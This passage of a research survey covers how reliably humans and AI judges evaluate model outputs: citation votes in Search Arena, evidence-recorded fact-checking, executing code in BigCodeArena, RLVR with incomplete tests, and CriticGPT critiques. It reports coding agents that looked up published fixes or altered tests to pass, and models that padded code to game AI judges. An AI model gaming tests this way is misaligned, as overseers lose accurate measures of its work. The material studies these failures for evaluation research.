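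Some true claims can't be supported by a quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. To support this directly, a model would have to list every president's occupations. If raters penalize unsupported claims, training will favor claims that are easy to support with a quotation, which aren't always the ones that best answer the question.

### Citations in Search Arena

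GopherCite's raters read the quotations because that was their job. Developers also collect preference labels from chatbot users, who don't have to read quotations. Nakano and colleagues worried that citations would make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative and lead people to rely on them too much.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied this using public votes. Users of their website asked a question, read responses from two anonymous chatbots with web search, and could vote for the better one. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which the chance of winning could depend on response features such as length. A positive coefficient means voters tended to favor responses with more of that feature.

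The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, so voters favored responses with more of them. To find out whether it mattered if the citations supported anything, the researchers took about 800 conversations and had a language model split the responses into claims. The model then read each cited page and judged whether it supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The results were:

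| Relation of the cited page to the claim | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Supports it | 0.285 |
| Irrelevant to it | 0.273 |
| Contradicts it | Not significant |

Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage as supporting ones. The researchers normalized the features, so one unit doesn't equal one citation. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response one unit ahead in supporting citations would beat an otherwise equal response 57.1% of the time, compared with 56.8% for irrelevant citations.

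We would expect this result if voters noticed citations but rarely opened them, but the analysis is correlational and doesn't prove that they did. Long responses have room for more citations, and length had an even larger coefficient of 0.334. A response with many citations may also cover more of the question, which is a fair reason to prefer it. The "irrelevant" category was also broad. In the examples they looked at, the researchers found connections that the model had made up, but also loosely related sources and claims that departed only slightly from the page.

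There is no clear sign that voters penalized a response for citing a page that contradicted its claim. This result is hard to interpret because voters may have caught some of these citations, or the sample may have had too few of them to show an effect.

The votes also don't measure accuracy well overall. The researchers tested ten of the chatbots on 500 short factual questions with known answers, and all of them got between 89% and 94% right, though their win rates in the arena ranged from 29% to 67%. The chatbot with the lowest win rate answered 91.2% of the questions correctly, and the one with the highest answered 90.6% correctly. Only about a fifth of users' prompts were simple factual questions, so voters had many other reasons to prefer one response over another. Miroyan and colleagues say they don't treat the preferred response as the correct one.

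GopherCite's raters and Search Arena's voters both had evidence available, so the difference is probably in what they had to do with it. The raters were screened, shown a short quotation and asked specifically whether it supported the answer, while the voters got links and no instructions to check them. A citation that nobody opens can't raise d, so it can only affect style luck, s.

### Raters who search for themselves

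A rater with a search engine can find evidence that the model left out. If a response quotes a forum post to support a limit of 5 grams of acetaminophen, the rater can look up the official limit. If a response cites only one of five studies of a supplement, the rater can find the other four.

Google gave search tools to the crowdworkers who helped train LaMDA, its dialogue model. It wanted to improve the model's groundedness, which *LaMDA* (2022) defines as how far a response contains claims that can be "referenced and checked against a known source". Groundedness is therefore closer to a measure of support than of truth. It stayed far below human performance as the model got larger, but letting the model call a retrieval system offered a way to improve it significantly.

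These results are more relevant to giving search to a model than to giving it to a rater. According to Menick and colleagues, LaMDA learned from human demonstrations how to query a search engine, and its training was fully supervised and did not use comparisons between responses. It showed users a web address without a quotation, so they had to find the relevant passage themselves.

In a second test of WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues removed the citations from its answers and hired new contractors to compare the answers with the top-voted ones from Reddit. They told the contractors to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them, and warned that answers might contain "subtly incorrect or fabricated information". Contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time.

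This result was better than the 56% against human-written answers with references, but the researchers considered it less meaningful, partly because checking facts without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. For example, someone who searches for whether a tax exemption applies to a trust will find many pages but may not be able to tell which one applies.

Raters may also search little, even when told to. Hosking and colleagues told their crowd-workers to search, and the workers still missed most of the factual errors in assertive responses. A verdict of "accurate" looks the same whether the rater read three articles or none. If two raters did search and still disagree, the developer can't tell which one found the better source.

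### Recording the passage

Requiring raters to record what they relied on solves this problem. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used this approach to build a Japanese test set for automated fact-checking. Their annotators judged single claims instead of comparing responses, but a developer could derive a preference label from these judgments by favoring the response with fewer false claims.

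The researchers took 85 questions based on misleading information from Japanese social media and collected two chatbot responses to each. A language model split the responses into 1,913 usable claims, or about 11 per response, and wrote a search query for each claim. The researchers kept up to ten results per claim, all from a list of 1,397 approved domains that included government sites, universities, newspapers and listed companies. They left out two fact-checking sites because articles there might give away the verdict.

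Three professional annotators then judged every claim independently. They read the candidate pages in order until they could decide, and chose one of three main labels: supported, refuted or not enough information. They recorded the page's address, the passage and the time. For a refuted claim, they also marked the smallest part that would have to change to make it true. For example, one response included the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. According to the recorded passage, ambulance users currently pay nothing, so the label is "refuted", as of February 15, 2026. The date matters because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time.

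Recorded passages also allow a better way to combine labels. When some annotators found no decisive evidence and another did, Niwa and colleagues kept the verdict that had evidence. They used a majority vote only when annotators disagreed about whether the claim was supported or refuted. If each of three annotators independently has a 40% chance of finding the decisive passage, at least one will find it 78% of the time, but a majority will find it only 35% of the time. HelpSteer2's filtering would tend to discard a finding made by only one annotator. The drawback of keeping it is that one annotator who misreads a passage can overrule two who were rightly unsure.

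To validate the labels, two more annotators relabeled 50 of the claims. All three labels matched for 47 of them (94%). With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 84% to 98%.

The 94% figure shows that people read a given passage in the same way, but it is little evidence of whether the original annotators had found the right passage, because the researchers gave that passage to the new annotators. If the passage was out of date, the new annotators would reach the same verdict from the same outdated text. Two more people shown the Red Bull quotation might well agree that it supports the answer. To test the search as well, the researchers would have to give new annotators only the claim, have them look for evidence themselves, and check whether they reached the same verdict.

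Niwa and colleagues' results for AI models suggest that much of the difficulty is in finding the passage. Six models scored between 0.69 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect, when they were given the deciding passage, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find the evidence among the candidate pages. People may not have the same trouble, but the relabeling exercise gives no reason to assume they don't.

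The search was also fairly narrow. Annotators chose only from pages that a search engine had ranked and the researchers had filtered. The final label was "not enough information" for 29% of the claims, even though all but two claims in the dataset had at least one page to read. Some of that 29% may be impossible to check, such as a rumor about a private agreement, but for others the answer may have been on a page outside the approved list. Menick and colleagues predicted that approved lists would have this gap in coverage.

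Annotators could mark a claim that something never happened as supported without recording a passage. For example, they did this when a response said that an agency had made no announcement about something and none of the candidate pages mentioned one. This is a practical answer to the problem of the AI-researcher president. However, finding no announcement in ten pages is weak evidence that there wasn't one, and other people have no passage to check the label against.

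### What it costs to check a claim

Each judgment by one annotator took about three minutes and cost $2.50, so three judgments per claim cost $7.50. That seems cheap until one multiplies it by the number of claims in a response. A preference label covers two responses, which at 11.3 claims each makes 22.6 claims. Only about a quarter of the claims in this dataset directly answered the question, so a developer could save money by checking just those. At the same rates, the cost of one preference label would be:

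| Claims checked in each pair | Annotators per claim | Working time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 3.4 hours | $170 |
| All | 1 | 1.1 hours | $57 |
| Direct answers only | 3 | 51 minutes | $43 |
| Direct answers only | 1 | 17 minutes | $14 |

WebGPT's contractors spent about ten minutes on each comparison, and the researchers collected roughly 21,500 comparisons. With three annotators checking every claim, a dataset of that size would cost about $3.6 million. These estimates assume that other claims take as long to check as the Japanese ones did, and leave out the cost of preparing the candidate pages. Each claim would probably take longer to check if annotators had to search the open web.

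Checking only the direct answers would catch a wrong acetaminophen limit if the user had asked for the limit, but not if a response about treating headaches mentioned it in passing. Using one annotator saves more money, but if each annotator has a 40% chance of finding the decisive passage, as in the earlier example, the share of claims for which someone finds it falls from 78% to 40%.

A developer could also record passages for a small random sample and use them to estimate how accurate the cheaper labels are. At $170 a pair, 500 pairs would cost $85,000. Anyone who later doubts a label in the sample could start from its recorded passage instead of from scratch, though they would still need to look at other passages to check that it was the right one.

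## Running code before judging it

Checking a claim against sources takes minutes and can still leave the rater unsure. A program is easier to check in one respect, because the rater can run it and see what happens, often within seconds.

Reading code is a poor substitute for running it, even for programmers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged model-written assertions (statements about how a piece of code should behave). They judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones only 49% of the time, and were about equally confident in both judgments.

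AI raters that only read code have a similar weakness. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one trained to pass tests and the other to win an AI judge's approval. Running their programs showed a clear difference between the versions. A judge that only read the programs scored the versions almost the same once each had made 128 attempts at a problem. But a single approved attempt counted as success, so the judge had many chances to make a mistake.

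### Two tests and an empty list

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the most common number in a list. If there is a tie, it should return the smallest of the tied numbers, and if the list is empty, it should return None. A model writes this:

```python
def most_common(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if numbers.count(n) > numbers.count(best):
            best = n
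    return best
```

The function takes the first number as its best guess and replaces it whenever it finds a number that occurs more often. It works on simple lists but fails on others:

| Input | Correct result | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 3] | 3 | Returns 3 |
| [2, 2, 5] | 2 | Returns 2 |
| [5, 2, 2, 5] | 2 | Returns 5 |
| [] (an empty list) | None | Crashes |
| 100,000 numbers | The right number, almost at once | Runs for minutes |

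The function crashes on the empty list because the list has no first number to take. It is slow on the long list because it counts through the whole list twice for every number in it. That makes 20 billion comparisons, which take 200 seconds at 100 million comparisons a second. A function that kept a running tally would need to go through the list only once.

A rater who tries only the first two lists will get a false positive and accept this function. If the other response in the pair is correct, it will also pass both tests, so the rater will have to choose between them on style.

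The rater might have done better by also reading the code. An experienced programmer may notice that the second line fails on an empty list, even without thinking to test one. Running the code still catches mistakes that a reader overlooks.

The tie is the hardest failure to notice because the function returns a plausible number. Running the code exposes this error only if the rater knows the correct result.

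In a study reported in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), one task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, with ties going to the pair that came first alphabetically. The 17 participants, mostly students, got five AI suggestions, none of them correct. Three submitted a wrong program without realizing it. One had never run the code. The other two had run a single suggestion on the input provided, which contained a tie, and didn't notice that the result was wrong. One of those two had relied partly on a false code comment about ties being resolved alphabetically.

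All three were among the nine participants who had to press a button to run the code. The other eight used an editor that continuously displayed the program's intermediate values, and none of these participants unknowingly submitted a wrong program for this task. This suggests that making results easier to see may help, but the study was small and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

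### Security and maintenance

Some faults don't show up in ordinary use. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test for a function that writes users' messages to a log. The test gives the function the message "Hello, World!" and checks the format of the log. A function can pass this test and still let an attacker forge a log entry by sending a message that contains a line break. To find the flaw, a rater has to think of sending a hostile message.

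Such flaws are common in working programs. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), six coding agents passed tests of ordinary behavior on between 73.6% and 91.3% of 450 tasks. No agent passed both those tests and the security tests on more than 25.1% of tasks. So for every agent, at least about two-thirds of the working programs failed a security test.

Running a program also doesn't show how hard it will be to change later. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a small comparison of three models, counted "code smells", signs of poor structure. In one part of the study, GPT-4.1's programs had the fewest mistakes but the worst quality, while DeepSeek's needed the most corrections but had the fewest code smells. In a Python task, though, DeepSeek's best program did well on both correctness and quality.

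### BigCodeArena

In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a website where people could run two programs before choosing between them. Two anonymous models each write a program for the user's request. The site installs any libraries the programs need and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage faulty code can do. The result might be printed text, an error message, a chart, a web page or a game. The site waits until both programs have run before showing either, so that users don't favor the faster model.

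Users can click around in the result, edit the code and run it again. They then vote for one response, a tie, or "both bad". They can also give separate votes on correctness, efficiency, maintainability and other qualities.

Over five months in 2025, the site collected 14,123 conversations with ten models from more than 500 IP addresses. Participants were unpaid. The researchers recruited 15 of them for their programming experience and gave them detailed guidelines. The researchers kept only the 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which code had been run.

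The filter suits the site's purpose, but it also removed the votes of people who hadn't run the code. The paper doesn't compare voters who ran the code with voters who only read it, so it doesn't show how much running code improves human labels. Zhuo and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim that people often misjudge code they haven't run.

To check whether other people would vote the same way, two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 of the conversations, spending up to ten minutes on each pair. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The votes are therefore fairly consistent, but nobody ran a test suite to find out which programs were correct.

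Many users tested the programs only briefly. Of 5,557 recorded sessions with web pages, games and other interfaces, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In one example, a user asked for an event planner, tested it by entering a placeholder event, then complained that the design was boring and asked for more emojis. Half a minute is enough time to check that a form accepts an event, but probably too little to also check that it rejects one that ends before it starts.

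### AI raters with and without the results

The researchers turned the 4,731 votes into a benchmark for AI raters called BigCodeReward. Each AI rater judged the same pairs twice, once from the code alone and once with the results of running it, such as printed output, error messages and screenshots. It could choose either response or a tie, and the researchers counted "both bad" as a tie. Accuracy here means the share of pairs in which the AI rater's choice matched the human vote:

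| AI rater | Code only | With results | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% | +9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.9% | 62.2% | +8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% | +7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.8% | 60.1% | +7.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.3% | 64.5% | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 56.0% | 61.9% | +5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% | +5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7% | 60.0% | +5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% | +4.4 |
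| Gemma 3 27B | 58.2% | 61.1% | +2.9 |
| GLM-4.5V | 53.0% | 55.2% | +2.2 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 44.2% | 46.2% | +2.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 49.0% | 50.7% | +1.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% | −7.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% | −10.5 |

Thirteen of the 15 models matched the votes more often when they had the results, and the median change was a gain of 5.3 points. The researchers suggest that the two models that did worse have trouble combining images with text. Even the best score, 66.2%, is well below the experts' agreement with the votes.

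This accuracy differs from label accuracy (A) because it is measured against human votes, not ground truth. *CriterAlign* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes the task as predicting human preferences. Suppose a voter chose an attractive program that loses the user's data and rejected a plain one that works. An AI rater that chose the plain one would be marked wrong, even though its instructions put correct implementation of the requested features first.

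The gains by task give some indication of whether the models were getting better at recognizing working programs or at seeing what voters liked. Among the 13 models that improved, the average gain was 13.7 points for diagrams, 6.8 for problem solving, 5.4 for games and 3.4 for web design. A screenshot of a diagram shows both its content and its appearance, so the largest gain could have come from either kind of improvement. The gain for problem solving is better evidence that execution results help models judge correctness, since the output of an algorithm is often just text. Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains in problem solving as smaller, but by their own figures they were larger than those for games and web design.

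The comparison has two other weaknesses. The AI raters saw only the initial screenshots, while voters could use the programs, so the benchmark may understate how much a full test would help. The instructions also differed between the two conditions. When the AI raters had no execution results, they were told to focus on "code quality, structure, and theoretical correctness", which may have drawn their attention away from what voters cared about.

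### Programs with a screen

A rater who runs a web page or game may still judge it by appearance. Just as tidy formatting and confident comments may impress someone who only reads the code, smooth animation and a pleasant color scheme may impress a rater who runs it but never checks whether the "save" button works.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team on training coding models, notes that human evaluators tend to prefer visually impressive pages that don't work properly. The team found that detailed rubrics reduced this tendency. Raters are more likely to press every button if they have to check whether each one works. The team's rubrics for 671 web tasks averaged 25.9 items, of which 37.7% concerned function and 13.3% visual quality.

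Appearance alone can affect how people vote on computer-generated 3D objects. In *3D Arena* (2025), a more attractive rendering style raised the score of output from the same underlying model by 78 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 61% of the time. The paper connects this to the aesthetic-usability effect, the tendency to think attractive designs are easier to use.

Raters sometimes notice when a program is broken. *WebCraftBench* (2026) compared automatic scores for web applications with 197 human votes that other annotators had reviewed and corrected. Among the 50 pairs with the largest differences in score, the votes matched the scores in all but one. In that pair, the rater chose a polished application that crashed when used for its main purpose over a plainer one that worked. One mismatch in 50 is reassuring, but in many of the other pairs the better-looking application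 may also have been the one that worked.

A judge that sees only a screenshot is even easier to satisfy than a person with a mouse, because a screenshot can't show what happens after a click. When the Qwen team trained models with rewards from AI judges that looked at source code and static screenshots, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. An AI judge that saw a recording of the page in use didn't have this problem, and training with it also produced better pages.

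### Tests in place of labels

If a program can check whether a response is correct, a developer may not need a preference label. This is the idea behind reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers now use RLVR widely to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The model being trained writes several programs for the same task, often eight. A computer runs each one against a set of tests and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the group's average. If two of the eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, so training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the comparison doesn't change the model.

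In the formula for label accuracy, the tests fix the error weight, w, at 1, because a program gets no reward if they find any error. Style luck, s, drops out because an incorrect program whose errors the tests miss gets the same reward as a correct one, regardless of how well either is commented. Label accuracy then depends only on the detection rate, d.

The method needs tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems with a definite answer, programming exercises with tests, and requests for data in a fixed format. Bug fixes also work if the project already has suitable tests. The Qwen team collects bug fixes from changes that developers made to software on GitHub. It accepts a set of tests only if they fail on the code before the fix and pass on the code after it. Essays, legal advice and web page designs have no equivalent test.

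### Incomplete tests

The function for the most common number would earn the full reward every time if it were tested only on the first two lists in the table. More training wouldn't correct this, because the same program passes the same tests whenever the model writes it. Research on noisy rewards found that training still works when up to 15% of attempts get wrong verdicts, but those errors were random and tended to cancel out.

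Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much incomplete tests affect training. He trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy got its rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a separate set of about 105 per task. He repeated this with five random seeds, then with two other models.

In the main experiment, the original tests accepted 2,821 programs that failed the larger set. Zhang checked them all and found that 47.57% contained real bugs. The rest failed because of differences or faults in the tests. The incomplete tests raised the measured reward by 8.37 percentage points, with no matching improvement on new tasks.

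The incomplete tests still did little measurable harm. On new tasks, the copy trained with more tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, and Zhang could rule out an average difference of more than about 0.75 points. The wrong programs that earned rewards were mostly kinds the model had written before training, and they didn't become more common. But the models were small and trained for only 400 steps on short tasks, and Zhang doesn't claim that the result would hold for larger models.

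The Qwen team had a much worse experience with agents that fix bugs in real software, some of which looked up the published fix online or changed the tests. Across three benchmarks, an average of 28.57% of attempts passed the tests while using a suspicious shortcut, and 40.22% passed without one. When the team monitored the agents during training and penalized the shortcuts, passes with a shortcut fell to 0.56% of attempts and passes without one rose to 60.53%. Both figures depend on the monitor, so a pass that used an undetected shortcut would count as a pass without one.

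Tests can also reject correct programs. The Qwen team found tests that required a program to reproduce a typo a careful programmer would have corrected, and others that checked for something unrelated to the request. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing the checking program before training by giving it many unusual answers and seeing whether it accepts any wrong ones. The paper found that realistic bugs in checking programs could cause them to reward wrong answers in math and structured data as well as code.

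### What is left for raters

Raters are still useful when several programs pass every test. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) had programmers choose between two solutions to the same problem that differed in one respect, such as the number of comments. If both solutions work, neither choice is incorrect, so it makes sense to ask people which they prefer. Raters can also judge how easy a program is to maintain, how pleasant it is to use, and how well the model explained it.

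Someone also has to decide whether the tests match what the user wanted. The Qwen team built an AI judge to check this, and it did worse at this than at judging whether the request was clear. In one of its better setups, it scored 78.7 out of 100 on the first task and 92.3 on the second, measured against human annotations. Raters can help by writing tests themselves, although their tests may miss the same cases as everyone else's.

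People who keep using a program can find errors that a short trial misses. The Qwen team collected 125,528 conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model classify the engineers' replies. After the opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative, 3.5% were positive, and the rest were neutral. Faulty execution accounted for 56.6% of the complaints. The neutral replies are harder to use as labels, because an engineer who moves on to the next request may have a working program or may not have found the bug yet.

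## Critiques written by a model

A rater who runs a program finds only the faults they think to test for. A critique, or list of alleged faults, can give them more to test. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which the task was to write a Python function that opens only files in a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with the folder's path. This looks sensible and works on most files a rater would try. According to another model's critique, however, a folder with a similar name could get around the check. The rater can confirm this in a minute, because the path of a file in /safedir2 also starts with "/safedir".

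Finding that bug takes some experience with security, but confirming it takes only a hint and a test. When a flaw is easier to confirm than to find, a critique can raise a rater's detection rate, d, even though the rater's own knowledge hasn't changed. Some tasks don't have this gap. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a plan to solve climate change, where judging a criticism may mean answering an economic question as hard as the original one.

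### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained models to criticize summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. Each summary answered a question about a passage, such as what happened to one of the characters. Raters listed as many flaws in a summary as they could, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

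Raters with critiques found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for raters without help, and rated those summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but raters also found more serious ones.

A longer list of flaws may include false criticisms that raters accepted. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw, and record the flaw. Raters found the recorded flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques. If we treat these figures as values of d, with the error weight, w, at 1 and style luck, s, at 0.5, label accuracy would rise from 0.64 to 0.73.

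The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 73% of the criticisms from unassisted raters and 71% of those from assisted raters. Assisted raters made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

One of the misleading summaries said that soldiers had come to take a girl's mother, when they had come for her father. An assisted rater recorded the error, marked it as critical, and still gave the summary 7 out of 7. This was probably a slip, but it shows that a rater can find an error with a critique's help and still not count it in the rating.

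Listing flaws is also a different task from choosing between two responses. Saunders and colleagues had first tried giving raters critiques for comparisons, in the experiment closest to real preference labeling. They used the combined judgment of five unassisted raters as the correct answer. Critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques produced only small improvements that could have been noise. The researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labeling. The test may have understated how much the critiques helped, because if all five unassisted raters missed a flaw, a rater who found it with a critique's help would have been marked wrong.

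### Flaws the model doesn't mention

A critic is less useful if it can detect a flaw but leaves it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues also trained their critique-writing model to judge, yes or no, whether a summary had any flaw, which let them compare what it could detect with what it described in its critiques.

The researchers had the model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they took the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed when asked for a yes-or-no judgment. In the second, the model criticized both summaries, a person rated how valid and severe each criticism was, and the researchers took the summary with the less serious criticism. If the critiques conveyed everything the model could detect, the second method should have worked about as well as the first. It worked less well for summaries, and the gap stayed about the same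 as models got larger.

The gap also appeared in a type of logic puzzle, but choosing by critique worked better than the yes-or-no judgment for addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

The gap in summaries may exist because the model detects real flaws it can't describe. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it may instead recognize a particular labeler's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries tend to be worse. In that case, the model would be judging by appearance and would have no hidden flaw to report.

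### Planting bugs

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained to criticize code. They used RLHF, so they needed people to rate the critiques. This brought back the original problem, because a rater who can't tell whether a program is correct may also be unable to tell whether a criticism of it is correct.

Their solution was to create errors that the rater already knew about. A contractor would:

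1. edit a subtle bug into a program ChatGPT had written
2. describe the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code
3. run an existing critic on the program and check that it missed the bug at least once in three tries
4. rate three model-written critiques alongside their own description

The third step made the bugs noticeably subtler, even though the researchers didn't strictly enforce it. In the last step, contractors scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, whether it included nitpicks or invented bugs, and how helpful it was overall. The researchers trained the critic's reward model on the overall ratings.

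The planted bug provides ground truth for one fault in each program. Contractors agreed more often about critiques when they had a known bug to refer to, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. But planted bugs are better for checking whether a critique misses a fault than whether it invents one, because the contractor still has to work out whether any other alleged fault, such as a memory leak, is real.

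### Coverage and false claims

A critique with ten complaints is more likely to include the real bug than one with two, but it is also more likely to include a false complaint. McAleese and colleagues used a search procedure to control this tradeoff after training.

The procedure makes the critic quote part of the program and comment on it. It generates four versions and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then extends each of those with another quotation and comment, again in four versions, and keeps the best two. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the procedure picks the one with the highest total:

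total = reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two quotations scores 1.0 and a longer one with five scores 0.4. If each quotation adds a bonus of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. If the bonus is 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and the longer one ranks higher. A developer can therefore select longer or shorter critiques by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic.

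The researchers don't know which setting gives the best preference labels. To find out, they would have had to collect labels and train a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

### CriticGPT and human reviewers

The human reviewers in this study came from the pool of contractors who worked on ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

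Even so, CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred the model's critiques in 63% of cases on programs with naturally occurring errors. MSPowerUser's *OpenAI finds GPT-4 human reviewers aided by CriticGPT outperform non-AI counterparts* describes the comparison differently, as a preference over ChatGPT's critiques, so quotations of the figure may mean either one. Neither set of bugs was neutral, because the planted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data and a person had already caught all the natural ones.

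The researchers also tested contractors working with CriticGPT. These contractors started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added their own.

| Compared with | Thoroughness of contractors using CriticGPT | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Higher | More |
| CriticGPT alone | About the same | Fewer |

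The contractors mainly helped by removing false claims. For a given level of thoroughness, contractors working with the critic made fewer false claims than any version of the critic alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the post that announced CriticGPT, reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

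### Answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of which wasn't code. They chose answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic alleged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

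The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the fourfold difference doesn't measure how much critiques help people find missed errors.

Suppose second raters without critiques would downgrade 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. If the critic flags 250 answers and reviewers downgrade 24% of those, they also downgrade 60, and these could be the same 60. In that case, the critic has picked out the suspicious answers but hasn't helped anyone see an error they would otherwise have missed. If it flags 500, reviewers downgrade 120 at the same rate, and unassisted raters would have left at least half of those alone. A fairer test would have second raters judge the flagged answers without seeing the critiques.

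A critic that only picks out suspicious answers could still save a developer money. If the downgrades are correct, a review of a flagged answer is four times as likely to find a serious problem as a review of a randomly chosen "flawless" answer. But some downgrades may be mistakes, because a reviewer could have believed a false criticism.

### What false alarms cost

The formula for label accuracy, A, leaves out false alarms, which are hard to ignore when a model is supplying the criticisms. Let f be the chance that an invented fault sinks the correct response when no real error has decided the label. In those cases, the correct response wins only if it avoids this and also wins on style:

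A = dw + (1 − dw)(1 − f)s

With d = 0.8, w = 1, s = 0.5 and f = 0.25, this gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875, compared with 0.90 with no false alarms. The table compares several invented critics, all with w = 1 and s = 0.5.

| Critic | d | f | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Finds errors and invents none | 0.8 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Finds errors and invents some | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
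| Finds slightly more errors and invents many | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Finds nothing new and invents some | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

False alarms matter only when the critic misses the real error, so they do little damage if the critic finds most errors and more as it gets weaker. The critic in the last row makes labels worse than they would be with no critic.

The apparent advantage of long critiques full of complaints in the fourth row depends on the rater always giving a real error more weight than an invented one, which is hard for someone who sees ten alleged faults in each response. If the long critique also lowers w to 0.8, accuracy falls to 0.755, which is still better than with no critic but much worse than with a shorter critique that the rater can sort through.

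### Deferring to suggestions

A rater who accepts whatever the model suggests adds nothing to the label, and some evidence indicates that people tend to accept suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers assigned themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

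When crowdworkers saw no suggestions, their majority labels included only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. Showing crowdworkers GPT-4's choices first raised this to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. Crowdworkers with suggestions were no faster, but most of the groups that saw them reported more confidence in their answers.

The suggestions also made agreement among crowdworkers a poor sign of quality. All five chose the same label as GPT-4 in 8% of cases without suggestions, and in 38% of cases when the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's choices.

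The same influence can make a model look better than it is. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Spurthi Tallam, writing in the Hindustan Times, calls a benchmark made this way a "rubber stamp".

These labels depended on interpretation, so the study doesn't show that the crowdworkers became less accurate. GPT-4's suggestions may sometimes have been better than the labels people would have chosen alone. Unlike a suggested label, a critique also gives a reason that the rater can check. CriticGPT's contractors deleted many of its comments rather than accepting everything.

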